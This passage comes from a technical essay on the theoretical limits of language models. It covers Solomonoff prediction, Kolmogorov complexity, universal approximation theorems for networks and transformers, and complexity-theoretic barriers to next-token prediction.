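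If the program that we assumed had written the corpus is $10^{14}$ bits long, the guarantee is useless. It limits the excess loss to 6.7 bits per token, but Llama-3.3-70B's entire loss on the Reddit stories that Zhong and colleagues measured was about 3.7 bits per token. The limit is so loose because the program is longer than the compressed corpus, which would take about $7\times10^{13}$ bits at roughly one bit per character.

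A large $K(\mu)$ doesn't mean that $M$ would predict badly, since the theorem gives only an upper limit on its error. If a much shorter program came close to $\mu$, the comparison with other predictors would still guarantee that $M$ did nearly as well as that program.

### Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner

Chater and Vitányi applied Solomonoff's theorem to a dispute about how children learn to speak. Children hear what people say, but hardly anyone tells them which sentences are impossible. According to the "poverty of the stimulus" argument, which Chomsky made famous, this isn't enough information to learn a grammar, so some of the grammar must be innate. A 1967 theorem by Mark Gold seemed to support this, because it showed that even fairly simple classes of languages can't be identified from examples alone.

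Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner predicts speech with $M$. Suppose that after some sentence it gives a share $\Delta$ of its probability to words that the grammar doesn't allow. This adds at least $-\log_2(1-\Delta)$ bits of excess loss, which is never less than $1.44\,\Delta$. Since the total excess loss is at most $K(\mu)$, these shares add up to at most $K(\mu)/1.44$ over an endless corpus. With the illustrative $10^9$ bits and 15 trillion words, a learner that guessed each next word by sampling would make at most about one ungrammatical guess in 22,000. Chater and Vitányi prove a similar limit on how often the learner greatly underestimates the probability of the word that comes next.

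This applies to rules that linguists had thought unlearnable. English allows "John is too stubborn to talk to" but not "John is too stubborn to visit anyone who talked to". A learner who never mastered the difference would make prediction errors every time such a sentence came up. Over an endless corpus, the total error would be infinite, which contradicts the theorem. The learner uses absence as evidence. After hearing "went" thousands of times and "goed" never, it can be fairly sure that "goed" isn't a word.

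Chater and Vitányi's result is consistent with Gold's theorem because Gold set a stricter standard for learning. His learner had to identify exactly which sentences belong to the language, and had to succeed on any sequence of examples, including one in which "goed" is correct but first appears after a billion uses of "went". Chater and Vitányi require only good predictions on the kind of text that people are likely to produce.

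Their result about producing language comes closest to the question of human-like text. The learner listens to a long conversation $x$ and then joins in by sampling a continuation $y$ from $M$. For any fixed $y$,

$$\frac{M(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \to 1$$

with probability approaching 1 as $x$ gets longer, provided that the true probability of $y$ stays above some positive number. Chater and Vitányi conclude that in the limit the learner speaks indistinguishably from the community it learned from. They add that real speakers do more than blend in, since they say things that reflect their own beliefs and goals. The convergence result also says nothing about speed, and the condition on $y$ is restrictive, because even an ordinary sentence is wildly improbable in most contexts.

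### Sutskever's version for unsupervised learning

In a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used compression to explain why learning from unlabelled data should help with a particular task. Let $X$ be a large collection of web pages and $Y$ a small set of translation exercises. A good compressor that processes both together will use patterns in $X$ to encode $Y$ in fewer bits. If $Y$ takes a million bits by itself but only 400,000 given $X$, then $X$ has contributed 600,000 bits of useful information about the exercises.

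The ideal is $K(Y \mid X)$, the length of the shortest program that prints $Y$ when it can consult $X$. Any computable method of using $X$ to compress $Y$ is itself a program, so it can beat this ideal by no more than the length of its own description. Compressing everything together is just as good, because up to a small logarithmic term

$$K(X, Y) = K(X) + K(Y \mid X)$$

These statements are theorems. Sutskever also suggests that training a large network by gradient descent approximates a search for short programs, but this is an analogy. It is plausible, since a network's layers can carry out small computations and training finds computations that compress the data. However, there is no proof that the result is close to the shortest program.

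### What the guarantee depends on

The most obvious limit is that $M$ is uncomputable. We can approach $M(x)$ from below by running more programs for longer, but we never know how close we are. No computable predictor has the same guarantee as $M$. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing the next bit to which it gives the lower probability. The predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol of this sequence, while $M$'s total loss is finite because a program containing a copy of the predictor can generate the sequence.

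People don't write to defeat one particular predictor, so a guarantee that covers fewer sources might be enough. Chater and Vitányi leave open how much worse a realistic learner would predict than the ideal one. It could do almost as well or, at the other extreme, its limited computing power could let it extract very little information about the language from text that contains plenty.

The constant also depends on the reference machine, the computer on which we measure program length. Chater and Vitányi estimate that common grammar formalisms differ by hundreds or at most thousands of bits, which is negligible over a large corpus. A million-bit interpreter adds less than 0.0000001 bits per token over 15 trillion tokens. But if the goal is to imitate one person from 100,000 tokens of their letters, the same interpreter could add ten bits per token. Someone could even choose a machine with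 a trained language model built in, which makes $K(\mu)$ small without making human text any easier to learn.

Chater and Vitányi call the assumption that the source is computable a conjecture, which nobody can verify but evidence might someday refute. It is less restrictive than it sounds, because noise in the brain, the weather and election results can all count as random input, and the program only has to describe how text depends on them. The assumption would fail if, for instance, speech depended on a physical quantity at infinite precision. Someone who accepts Penrose's direct argument that human thought is uncomputable would also reject the assumption.

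The shortest description of a finite corpus also need not include a model of the human minds that produced it. Suppose that describing some habit of thought takes a million bits, and that knowing it saves one bit in every thousand tokens it affects. If it affects a trillion tokens, it saves a billion bits, and the shortest description will probably include it or something equivalent. If it affects only a million tokens, it saves a thousand bits, and recording the relevant words directly takes fewer bits than describing the habit.

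Fortnow points out that a distribution that gives all its probability to the one string $x$ also describes that string perfectly, but doesn't separate its structure from its accidental details. Separating them requires finding the simplest distribution of which $x$ is a typical example, and no computable procedure can do this in general. Chater and Vitányi note that even when a learner predicts well, the theorem concerns only its predictions. A learner could follow every rule of English grammar without representing the rules the way linguists do.

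### Programs that have to finish in time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A short program may take longer than the age of the universe to print its first word, so a small $K(\mu)$ would not mean that anyone could use the program to predict text. One remedy is to count only programs that finish within a time limit.

Fortnow writes $K^{\text{poly}}$ for the version whose limit is a fixed power of the string's length, and reworks the coding argument with it. For documents from a source $p$ and a model $q$ that a computer can evaluate quickly,

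$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[K^{\text{poly}}(x)\big] \le H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q) + K^{\text{poly}}(q)$$

up to small terms. The entropy $H(p)$ doesn't depend on the model, so the shortest description comes from minimising the sum of the other two terms, the model's divergence from the source and its own length. In a neural network, the length depends mainly on the number of weights. Once developers have fixed that number, the model with the lowest log loss gives the shortest description. Fortnow uses Kolmogorov complexity informally here. His argument explains why log loss is a sensible thing to minimise, but not whether training succeeds in minimising it.

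Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, asked whether a fast algorithm could do what Solomonoff's predictor does. If a program of $s$ bits generates the text in time $t$, a version of $M$ that includes only programs with a suitable time limit still has a total excess loss of at most about $s$ bits. This version, unlike $M$, is computable, but the obvious way to compute it is to try every program, which takes exponentially long.

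They prove that there is a much faster way if some efficient algorithm can estimate time-limited Kolmogorov complexity. In that case, an efficient predictor exists for every source that a fast program can simulate. To come within $\epsilon$ of the true probabilities at all but a fraction $\delta$ of positions, one of their algorithms needs a sequence of about

$$\frac{s}{\epsilon^2\,\delta}$$

symbols, ignoring a constant factor. With $s = 10^9$ and both margins at 0.1, that is $10^{12}$. They also show that no method, however slow, can need fewer than about $s/\epsilon^2$ symbols in general, which would be $10^{11}$ in this example. At $s = 10^{14}$ the minimum rises to $10^{16}$, far more than 15 trillion.

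The condition is probably false. It would imply that there are no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography relies on them. A predictor that could handle every efficiently generated source would have to predict the output of a good cipher, so no efficient predictor is universal if cryptography is secure. Human text may still be predictable, since most of it is nothing like the output of a cipher.

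The same point led Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, to propose a new measure of structure. Among all models that run within a time limit $T$, take the one that gives the shortest total description, counting both the model and the data encoded with it. The length of the model is the epiplexity $S_T$. The expected length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy $H_T$:

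$$\text{MDL}_T(X) = S_T(X) + H_T(X)$$

Coin flips have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best model of them is trivial. The output of a strong cipher also has high entropy for an observer with limited time, who can't find the key, even though its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Fortnow's theorem on pseudorandom sources is a related result about what a feasible model can learn.

A puzzle about synthetic data was one motive for the measure, according to *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies it to markets. Running a program on existing data can't add much information in Kolmogorov's sense, yet models learn useful things from playing against themselves. Chess shows how this can happen. The rules and a search procedure make a short program that would play perfectly with unlimited time, but in practice it would never finish. A player with limited time needs openings, endgame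 patterns and rules of thumb, which together take much longer to describe than that program.

Human text may be similar. A feasible learner needs a good model that runs quickly enough, and the length of that model may be far greater than $K(\mu)$. Epiplexity is defined as that length, but the definition doesn't give its value for human writing.

### Do trained networks come close to the ideal?

Wan and Mei (2025) argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that language models already approximate $M$. They use arithmetic coding to turn a trained model into a set of programs, each containing a compressed text and a random seed. Adding up $2^{-\ell}$ for the programs that produce $x$, where $\ell$ is a program's length, gives a computable quantity $\overline{M}(x)$. These programs are among those that contribute to $M(x)$, so $\overline{M}(x) \le M(x)$.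 A lower loss makes the compressed text shorter, which raises $\overline{M}(x)$ towards $M(x)$.

The proof works, but it shows very little about language models in particular. The same construction would turn Shannon's word-pair model into a set of programs, and improving that model would raise its $\overline{M}$ too. The inequality doesn't limit the remaining gap between a language model and $M$, so it doesn't show that the two are close. Wan and Mei also build the model's weights into the reference machine, so even a trillion bits of parameters add nothing to the length of the programs.

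Wan and Mei's second theorem is that the model's next-token probabilities approximate those of $M$. Their derivation shows that the probabilities match those of $\overline{M}$, which is unsurprising because $\overline{M}$ was built from the model. They assume the step from $\overline{M}$ to $M$. Their accounts of scaling laws and of learning from examples in the prompt rely on that step, so they are analogies. Wan and Mei also report experiments in which models classified text better when the prompt contained examples for which the model's predictions had been uncertain. This may be a useful technique, but other theories could explain the results equally well.

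A more direct approach is to train a network on the output of random programs. If the training data were samples from $M$, a network that reached the lowest possible loss would predict exactly as $M$ does. Nobody can draw such samples, because some random programs run forever, so experimenters stop the programs after a limited time. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) reports that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a model on this time-limited output in 2024 and showed that it approximates Solomonoff's predictor.

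Bloem supplies a theory for limited classes of programs. If we pick a program at random from a class $C$ and run it on coin flips, the total excess loss of the resulting distribution $m_C$ has a finite limit for every source in $C$, as it does for $M$. Bloem then shows how to widen the class by feeding the output of one random neural network into another. Repeating this $n$ times covers anything a universal computer can print in $n$ steps. However, the constant in the guarantee gets exponentially worse with $n$. If, for illustration, a random network had one chance in $2^{1000}$ of carrying out the right step, covering 1,000 steps would add about a million bits to the limit on excess loss.

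Bloem also trained transformers on about 20 million sequences of 512 characters generated by random networks. The training data contained no human writing, but the models predicted Wikipedia, a German book and computer code better than chance. They also beat a model that counted short character sequences in the same context, and larger transformers did better than smaller ones.

On most of the artificial tests, though, the transformers did no better than the counting model. One test repeatedly gave six random bits followed by the same six in reverse order. A perfect predictor would need half a bit per character, but the transformers failed to learn the pattern, which Bloem says a universal predictor should learn easily. So the experiments are evidence that some patterns carry over from random computation to human text, and that these networks are far from $M$.

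The choice of random programs also made a difference. Bloem compared the random networks with the universal machine that Grau-Moya and colleagues used, and suggested that the networks' built-in biases may suit human language better. In theory, changing the reference machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be important at the scale of real experiments.

Compression experiments measure how well models compress actual data. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues combined language models with arithmetic coding and found that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, could compress images and speech into smaller files than the standard formats PNG and FLAC. But those file sizes don't include the model, whose 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Including it would make the total far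 larger than the few gigabytes of data it compressed.

The sender can avoid sending the parameters if both sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and train them on each block of data after it has been transmitted. Both networks then change in the same way, and each block needs only as many bits as the current network's loss on it. As Hirahara and Nanashima recount, Blier and Ollivier used this method in 2018 and found that deep networks compress their training data very well even when the information needed to learn the parameters is included. The compressed length is the sum of the losses during training, including the high losses at the start. It gives an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, but can't show how far below that limit the true value lies.

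Hirahara and Nanashima proved, without unproven assumptions, that the connection between compression and prediction still holds when both have to be fast. An efficient algorithm can predict the next bit of a sequence, to any fixed accuracy at nearly all positions, if and only if an efficient program can compress the sequence block by block to nearly its entropy. They also construct a single family of algorithms that can predict every source that some efficient algorithm can predict, although they say that it may be too slow to use. The theorem does not establish whether human text is such a source, which has to be tested by experiment.

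Delétang and colleagues themselves warned that good compression doesn't strongly guarantee good generated text, as Hirahara and Nanashima note. The size of the compressed file measures the model's total loss, but how closely the model's writing resembles a person's depends on the excess loss.

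## What do universal approximation theorems prove?

Universal approximation theorems are about neural networks, which computers can run, unlike Solomonoff's predictor. If the right next-token probabilities are given by a function these theorems cover, then for any margin of error we choose, some network approximates them to within that margin.

### The theorem of 1989

The classical theorem is about networks with one hidden layer. Each of the $N$ units in that layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function $\sigma$, the activation function. The output is a weighted sum of the units:

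$$G(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x + b_j)$$

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, took $\sigma$ to be any continuous function that approaches 1 for large positive inputs and 0 for large negative ones. He proved that for every continuous function $f$ on the cube $[0,1]^d$ and every $\epsilon > 0$, some network $G$ with one hidden layer of $\sigma$ units satisfies $|G(x) - f(x)| < \epsilon$ at every point of the cube. The theorem requires a continuous function and a bounded input region, but it doesn't limit the number of units or the size of the weights.

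*Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proved this independently and allowed activation functions with jumps. It also covered nearly all discontinuous functions, if we accept large errors on a small fraction of inputs. *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Hornik, 1991) showed that any bounded, nonconstant, continuous activation function is sufficient. Hornik attributed universality to the layered architecture rather than to the activation function.

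Networks with some activation functions are not universal. If $\sigma$ is a polynomial of degree 3, every unit computes a polynomial of degree at most 3, and so does any sum of units, however many there are. ReLU, a popular activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, is unbounded, so Hornik's theorem doesn't cover it directly. But $\text{ReLU}(t) - \text{ReLU}(t-1)$ is a bounded ramp from 0 to 1, so networks of paired ReLU units are universal.

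### Building a function out of bumps

With a single input, the unit $\sigma(\lambda(x-a))$ rises from 0 to 1 around $x = a$, and for large $\lambda$ it is almost a step. Subtracting a step at $b$ from a step at $a$ gives a bump of height 1 between $a$ and $b$. To approximate $x^2$ from 0 to 1, we can cut the interval into ten equal pieces and put a bump on each, with the height of $x^2$ at the middle of the piece. The last bump should extend a little past 1. The slope of $x^2$ is at most 2 on this interval, and each point is at most 0.05 from the middle of its piece, so these 20 units keep the error below 0.1. Beyond the last bump the network's output is zero, while $x^2$ keeps growing, which is why the theorem needs a bounded region.

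With two inputs, a unit's step runs along a straight line across the whole plane, so a bump in one input forms a strip of height 1. Adding a bump in the other input forms a second strip, and the sum is 2 on the square where the strips cross and 1 on the rest of them. A second hidden layer with a step at 1.5 keeps only the square. One hidden layer is also enough, because parallel steps can build a wave in any direction, and sums of these waves can approximate any continuous function.

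The number of bumps grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing the range of each of $d$ inputs into ten pieces makes $10^{d}$ small cubes, each needing a bump, so 100 inputs would need $10^{100}$ bumps. Cybenko's proof is indirect and gives no count, but he strongly suspected that most problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms".

### Kolmogorov's other theorem

The Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem of 1957, which is unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity, gives an exact formula where Cybenko's theorem gives an approximation. Every continuous function of $n$ variables on a cube can be written as

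$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{q=1}^{2n+1} \varphi_q\!\left(\sum_{p=1}^{n}\psi_{pq}(x_p)\right)$$

where all the $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are continuous functions of one variable. Multiplication is an easy case, since $xy = \frac14(x+y)^2 - \frac14(x-y)^2$ uses only squares and sums. The inner functions $\psi$ are the same for every $f$, and only the outer functions $\varphi$ change.

This looks like a small network with two hidden layers, and Robert Hecht-Nielsen presented it as one in 1987. The difficulty is that the inner functions must together give each small block of the cube a separate address, so that the outer functions can supply the right value there. *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (2019) describes a construction that does this on finer and finer grids, for example in steps of a tenth, then a hundredth, then a thousandth. The resulting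 function is continuous but has irregularities at every scale. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) recounts proofs by several mathematicians that no continuously differentiable inner functions will work, so a better construction can't remove these irregularities.

Schmidt-Hieber (2020) points out in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* that the outer functions can vary wildly even when $f$ is smooth. So the formula replaces one function of many variables with several functions of one variable that may be harder to learn. Girosi and Poggio (1989) called the theorem irrelevant to neural networks in *Representation Properties of Networks*. Kurková (1991) replied in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant* that ordinary sigmoidal units can approximate all the one-variable functions, and estimated how many units this takes. Her version is sound, but it gives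 up the exact equality and the fixed number of units, which distinguished Kolmogorov's theorem from Cybenko's. More recently, *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2 Smoothness* (2025) made the same trade-off with smooth functions.

### The transformer version

A transformer uses the same parameters at every position in the text, and its attention layers compare tokens only in pairs, so it wasn't obvious that it could be universal. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) proved that it can be. Take any continuous function that maps sequences of $n$ tokens, each represented by $d$ numbers, to sequences of the same size. For any chosen margin, some transformer approximates that function on a bounded region with an average error below the margin. The layers can be very narrow, with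 two attention heads of size 1 and four hidden units, but the transformer may need a great many of them. It also needs adjustable position encodings, numbers that mark where each token stands, because otherwise it can't take word order into account.

Most of the proof concerns context. The word "I" has to get a different internal value in "I am happy" than in "I am Bob". The first layers round every input to a grid, and the attention layers then give each sequence its own label. Suppose the grid spacing is 0.25 and two tokens have the values 0 and 0.25. An attention layer adds four times the gap between them to the smaller value, which turns (0, 0.25) into (1, 0.25). The next layer does the same for the other token, which gives (1, 3.25). The larger final number is 3.25 for this pair, 6.5 for (0, 0.5) and 3.5 for (0.25, 0.5). It is different for every pair, so it can serve as the label. One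 more layer adds a large multiple of the label to both tokens, and the remaining layers convert each labelled token into the required output, one case at a time.

The number of layers grows like $n(1/\delta)^{dn}$, where $\delta$ is the grid spacing. If we write each token as 16 binary digits, which is enough for a vocabulary of 50,000, a context of 1,000 tokens needs about $10^{4819}$ layers. Yun and colleagues show that if we know only that the function is continuous, no construction can use substantially fewer parameters in the worst case.

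The theorem also assumes exact real numbers. Giving each possible context of 1,000 tokens its own number would take about 15,600 binary digits per number, while language models commonly calculate with 16. Yun and colleagues doubt that practical transformers, with their fixed depth, can label contexts exactly.

As stated, the theorem also limits only the error averaged over a continuous region, where the actual token sequences are isolated points with no volume, so the transformer could be wrong on every one of them. This is easy to fix by shifting the position encodings slightly at random, because if the average error is small enough, some shift works for all the sequences at once. Yun and colleagues add that their kind of universality neither implies nor follows from Turing completeness, which concerns computation on discrete symbols.

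### A lookup table would be enough

For a language model, we can prove the existence claim without any of this machinery. With 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, the number of possible contexts is

$$50{,}000^{1000} = \left(10^{4.699}\right)^{1000} \approx 10^{4699}$$

which is finite, so a lookup table with one row for each context would be enough. Continuity is no obstacle, since a continuous function can take any values we like at separate points. Hornik and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can fit any function on a finite set of points exactly, with one unit per point. That gives a network of about $10^{4699}$ units for each output. The observable universe has around $10^{80}$ atoms.

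To reach a conclusion about judges, we also need to turn the network's error into excess loss. If a network's raw scores are all within $\epsilon$ of the logarithms of the true probabilities, softmax changes each probability by a factor of at most $e^{2\epsilon}$, so the excess loss is at most $2\epsilon$ nats per token. A token that people never write in a given context has a true probability of zero, which has no logarithm, but we can replace the zero with a tiny positive number with negligible effect. If $\epsilon$ is 0.000005, Pinsker's inequality limits any judge's advantage on a document of 1,000 tokens to 0.07. So a network that writes indistinguishable text of this length exists.

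The proof uses no facts about language, however, so a network of the same size could also store a table that continues every prompt with nonsense.

### When a smaller network will do

These enormous sizes come from assuming almost nothing about the function. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, assumed more and got a much smaller network. Write $f$ as a combination of waves, where $\hat f(\omega)$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $\omega$, and add up the frequencies weighted by strength:

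$$C = \int |\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega$$

If $C$ is finite and the inputs lie within a distance $r$ of the origin, some network with $n$ units has an average squared error of at most

$$\frac{(2rC)^2}{n}$$

The number of inputs doesn't appear in this formula, although it can affect $C$ and $r$. The error can be averaged over any distribution of inputs, including the prefixes that people write. Barron's proof expresses $f$ as an average over infinitely many units and then picks $n$ of them at random. The error shrinks as $n$ grows, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer rather than on the country's population.

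Suppose a network must tell whether a string of 1,000 bits contains an even number of ones, answering +1 for even and −1 for odd. Changing any one bit reverses the answer, and a lookup table would need about $10^{301}$ rows. But the function has a short description as a single wave, the cosine of $\pi$ times the number of ones, so $C = \pi\sqrt{1000} \approx 99$. If we centre the bits around zero, $r$ is about 16 and $(2rC)^2$ is about ten million. A billion units therefore bring the squared error below 0.01, which means a wrong answer on at most 1% of strings. Far fewer units are enough in practice, because a network that adds up the bits and has one step for each possible change in the count needs only 1,000.

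Barron also compared networks with methods that add up a fixed list of functions and adjust only the coefficients, as traditional polynomial approximation does. Over the same class of functions, those methods can't guarantee a squared error smaller than the order of $(1/n)^{2/d}$ with $n$ terms and $d$ inputs. With 100 inputs, bringing this down to 0.01 takes $10^{100}$ terms, ignoring constants. Networks avoid the problem because the weights inside each unit can adapt to the function.

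The guarantee is weaker the larger $C$ is, and $C$ can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Barron lists many functions for which $C$ grows only in proportion to the number of inputs or its square root, and he expected that this would often be true of functions in science and engineering. Nobody knows the value of $C$ for the next-token probabilities of human text. Barron also had no proof that any algorithm could find the right weights in a reasonable time.

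### Polynomials are universal too

Many methods are universal approximators. Weierstrass proved in the nineteenth century that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval. Sums of sines and cosines can too, as can kernel methods that add up Gaussian bumps. Even Shannon's approach is universal for a bounded context if we count sequences as long as the context instead of pairs of words, since that produces the lookup table. None of these methods produces good English at a feasible size, so universality can't explain why transformers do.

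Hornik and colleagues thought their theorem showed that the successes of neural networks were not flukes, and that any failure must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or an output that the input doesn't determine. They were right about failures, but those causes cover almost everything that could go wrong. The theorem doesn't show that the successes weren't flukes, because it allows networks of unlimited size and the ones that succeeded were small. Barron's result is more informative, since it at least distinguishes networks from fixed lists of functions.

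Differences between architectures show up in experiments with models of a fixed size. Yun and colleagues took BERT, a transformer with 12 layers, and replaced some of the attention layers nearest the input with simpler convolutions, which combine only neighbouring tokens. Replacing one or two improved performance, but replacing more made it worse. We couldn't have predicted this from the universality theorem.

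The theorem is still useful against claims that networks can't represent something at all. Such claims are true of some networks. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a single-layer perceptron can't compute certain simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two bits is 1. Adding a hidden layer removes this limit, because the network can then give a high output when the bits sum to 1 and a low output when they sum to 0 or 2.

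Guerzhoy uses universal approximation in this way to classify the argument that language models lack world models as one about learnability. He treats Judea Pearl's argument that such models can't reason about interventions similarly, since Pearl gives no reason to think that networks lack the capacity. Guerzhoy's scheme allows two readings of Gary Marcus's argument about symbolic reasoning. Universal approximation is a good reply, at least for inputs of bounded length, if Marcus means that current architectures can't represent symbolic reasoning, but it doesn't answer the claim that such reasoning would take any neural network an infeasible amount of computation.

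Matching a mechanism's outputs is also different from representing the mechanism. The lookup table gives the same answers as a world model without containing one, which is why the philosopher Ned Block used such a table to question whether outputs can establish intelligence. Guerzhoy's point still holds, because we can approximate each step of a continuous mechanism with its own network and connect the networks in the same order. But a sceptic can claim that no network with a trillion parameters could do this, or none that has to produce each token after a fixed number of layers, and a theorem that allows $10^{4819}$ layers can't refute that claim.

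## Can a fixed amount of computation per token be enough?

A transformer with a hundred layers runs all hundred for every token, whether the token is the "of" in "a cup of" or the answer to a hard problem. A mathematician may work for a month and publish the result in one line. The chain-rule proof doesn't account for this difference in effort, because it takes the next-token probabilities as given, however long they would take to calculate. Some texts are quick to write even though nobody knows how to calculate their next-token probabilities in a reasonable time.

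### Two primes and their product

Suppose a writer picks the primes 89 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "The prime factors of 8633 are 89 and 97". When a model reaches the word "are", it has seen only the product and has to factor it to continue correctly. This is easy for a four-digit number. But if the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them instantly, while no known method can recover them from the product in a feasible time.

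Cao and Vempala state this as a formal result. A program that produces the whole document at once can pick two random primes of $n/4$ digits and multiply them in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. But for long enough documents, any efficient model that writes token by token has a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the correct distribution, where statistical distance is the largest advantage any judge could have in telling the two apart. The result assumes that factoring is hard, which is unproven, although much of modern encryption depends on it.

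A model might write only products that it can factor, such as multiples of a few memorised primes. A judge can detect this by running the same model on the product in the document. If the model finds the factors, that is evidence that the model wrote the document, because it would almost never factor a product that the human writer chose.

The difficulty comes from the order of the text. If the text is "89 times 97 is 8633", the model can choose the primes as it writes them and multiply afterwards. Other writing puts the result of hidden work first. A puzzle book, for example, prints the crosswords at the front and the solutions at the back, but the setter started from the solutions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has used such examples to argue that predicting text can be harder than writing it.

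### Sampling, scoring and predicting

A distribution is efficiently sampleable if a fast program using random numbers can produce each text with the right probability. It is efficiently computable, in Fortnow's definition, if a fast program can calculate the total probability of all texts up to any given one in dictionary order. Texts that share a prefix are adjacent in that order, so subtracting two of these totals gives the probability of the prefix, and the next-token probabilities follow by the chain rule. The converse also holds, so a distribution is efficiently computable exactly when a fast program can calculate its next-token probabilities.

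If a distribution's next-token probabilities can be computed efficiently, we can also sample from it efficiently by drawing one token at a time. The converse is false if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. If $f$ is such a function, a program can easily pick a random $x$ and write $f(x)$ followed by $x$, but a program that could efficiently calculate the next-token probabilities for this text could also recover $x$ from $f(x)$.

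Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, worked out how much loss limited computation can cause. They use a pseudorandom generator $g$, a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from coin flips. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. Let $x$ be a random seed of $n$ bits and $g(x)$ a string of $2n$ bits, and let the text be $g(x)$ followed by $x$. The seed determines the whole text, so the entropy is only $n$ bits, or a third of a bit per bit of text. But an efficient model can't do better than guessing on the first $2n$ bits. Its excess loss is at least $(1-\epsilon)n$ bits for any fixed $\epsilon > 0$ and large enough $n$, so its total loss is at least about two thirds of a bit per bit of text.

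This example also shows a limit to the link between compression and prediction. We can compress the text perfectly by keeping only $x$, since $g(x)$ can be recomputed from it. But to turn a code into a next-token predictor, we must add up the probabilities of all texts with a given prefix. Mazor and colleagues prove that this sum is fast to compute if the code preserves dictionary order, because the codewords of those texts are then adjacent and a binary search can find the first and last. Arithmetic coding preserves this order, but keeping only $x$ does not.

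*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) studies texts that are easy to score as a whole but hard to predict. Each text is a logical formula followed by a list of ones and zeros (true and false) that makes the formula true. One example is "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)" followed by 1101, which we can check by substituting the values. But to predict the first digit after a formula, a model has to determine whether any solution begins with 1.

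That can be as hard as solving an arbitrary formula. If a formula $F$ doesn't mention A, then "not A, or $F$" is true whenever A is 0, so it always has a solution. It has a solution with A equal to 1 exactly when $F$ has a solution. A model that can determine whether 1 can come next can therefore determine whether $F$ has a solution. Deciding this for any $F$ is the satisfiability problem, for which no fast general method is known.

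Lin and colleagues let the number of parameters grow as any fixed power of the text's length. Assuming only that models of this size can't solve satisfiability, as most complexity theorists believe, they show that no efficient next-token model gives positive probability to exactly the right texts. They also construct a case in which no such model gets every next-token probability right to within a constant factor. Both results hold however the parameters are found, so unlimited data and training wouldn't help.

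These results are about worst cases. A model that fails on the hardest formulas might still succeed on every formula anyone has written down. Lin and colleagues also don't know whether most languages whose strings can be checked quickly have the same problem.

Editing creates a similar gap, because writers often throw away drafts that fail a check. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) considers an efficient next-token model whose output has to pass a fast check. In some cases, no efficient next-token model can produce exactly the drafts that pass, unless every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a quick solution. We could still generate drafts until one passed, but that might take a very long time.

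Lin and colleagues compare four kinds of model, including energy-based models, which score whole texts without requiring the scores to add up to 1, and latent-variable models, which generate symbols that readers don't see.

| Kind of model | Reasonable size | Fast scoring of a text | Fast sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy-based model | Yes | Yes | No |
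| Next-token model with hidden symbols | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes |

The ordinary next-token model has all three advantages, but it can represent fewer distributions than the others.

### One pass through a transformer

So far, we have assumed the model can use any amount of computation per token that is polynomial in the length of the text. A transformer is more limited because it has the same number of layers however long the text is.

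Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a polynomial number of gates and a fixed number of layers. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. Such circuits can do many operations at once but only a few steps in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the parallel design that makes transformers practical to train at scale, and they suspect that any equally parallel architecture would have a similar limit.

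The proof assumes that each number inside the transformer is stored with precision proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. For a million tokens, that logarithm is about 20 bits, so the assumption is close to what real models use. Earlier proofs that transformers can run any program assumed infinite precision, which would let a single number store an entire text. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the limit to precision far beyond what anyone could compute with, so the result doesn't depend on coarse rounding.

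Most theorists believe that tracking five cups through a series of shuffles described in a text, and working out where each cup ends up, is outside TC⁰. One can follow the shuffles one at a time, but it is faster to combine neighbouring pairs of shuffles into single rearrangements, then combine pairs of the results, and so on. This takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the text, so it eventually exceeds any fixed number of layers.

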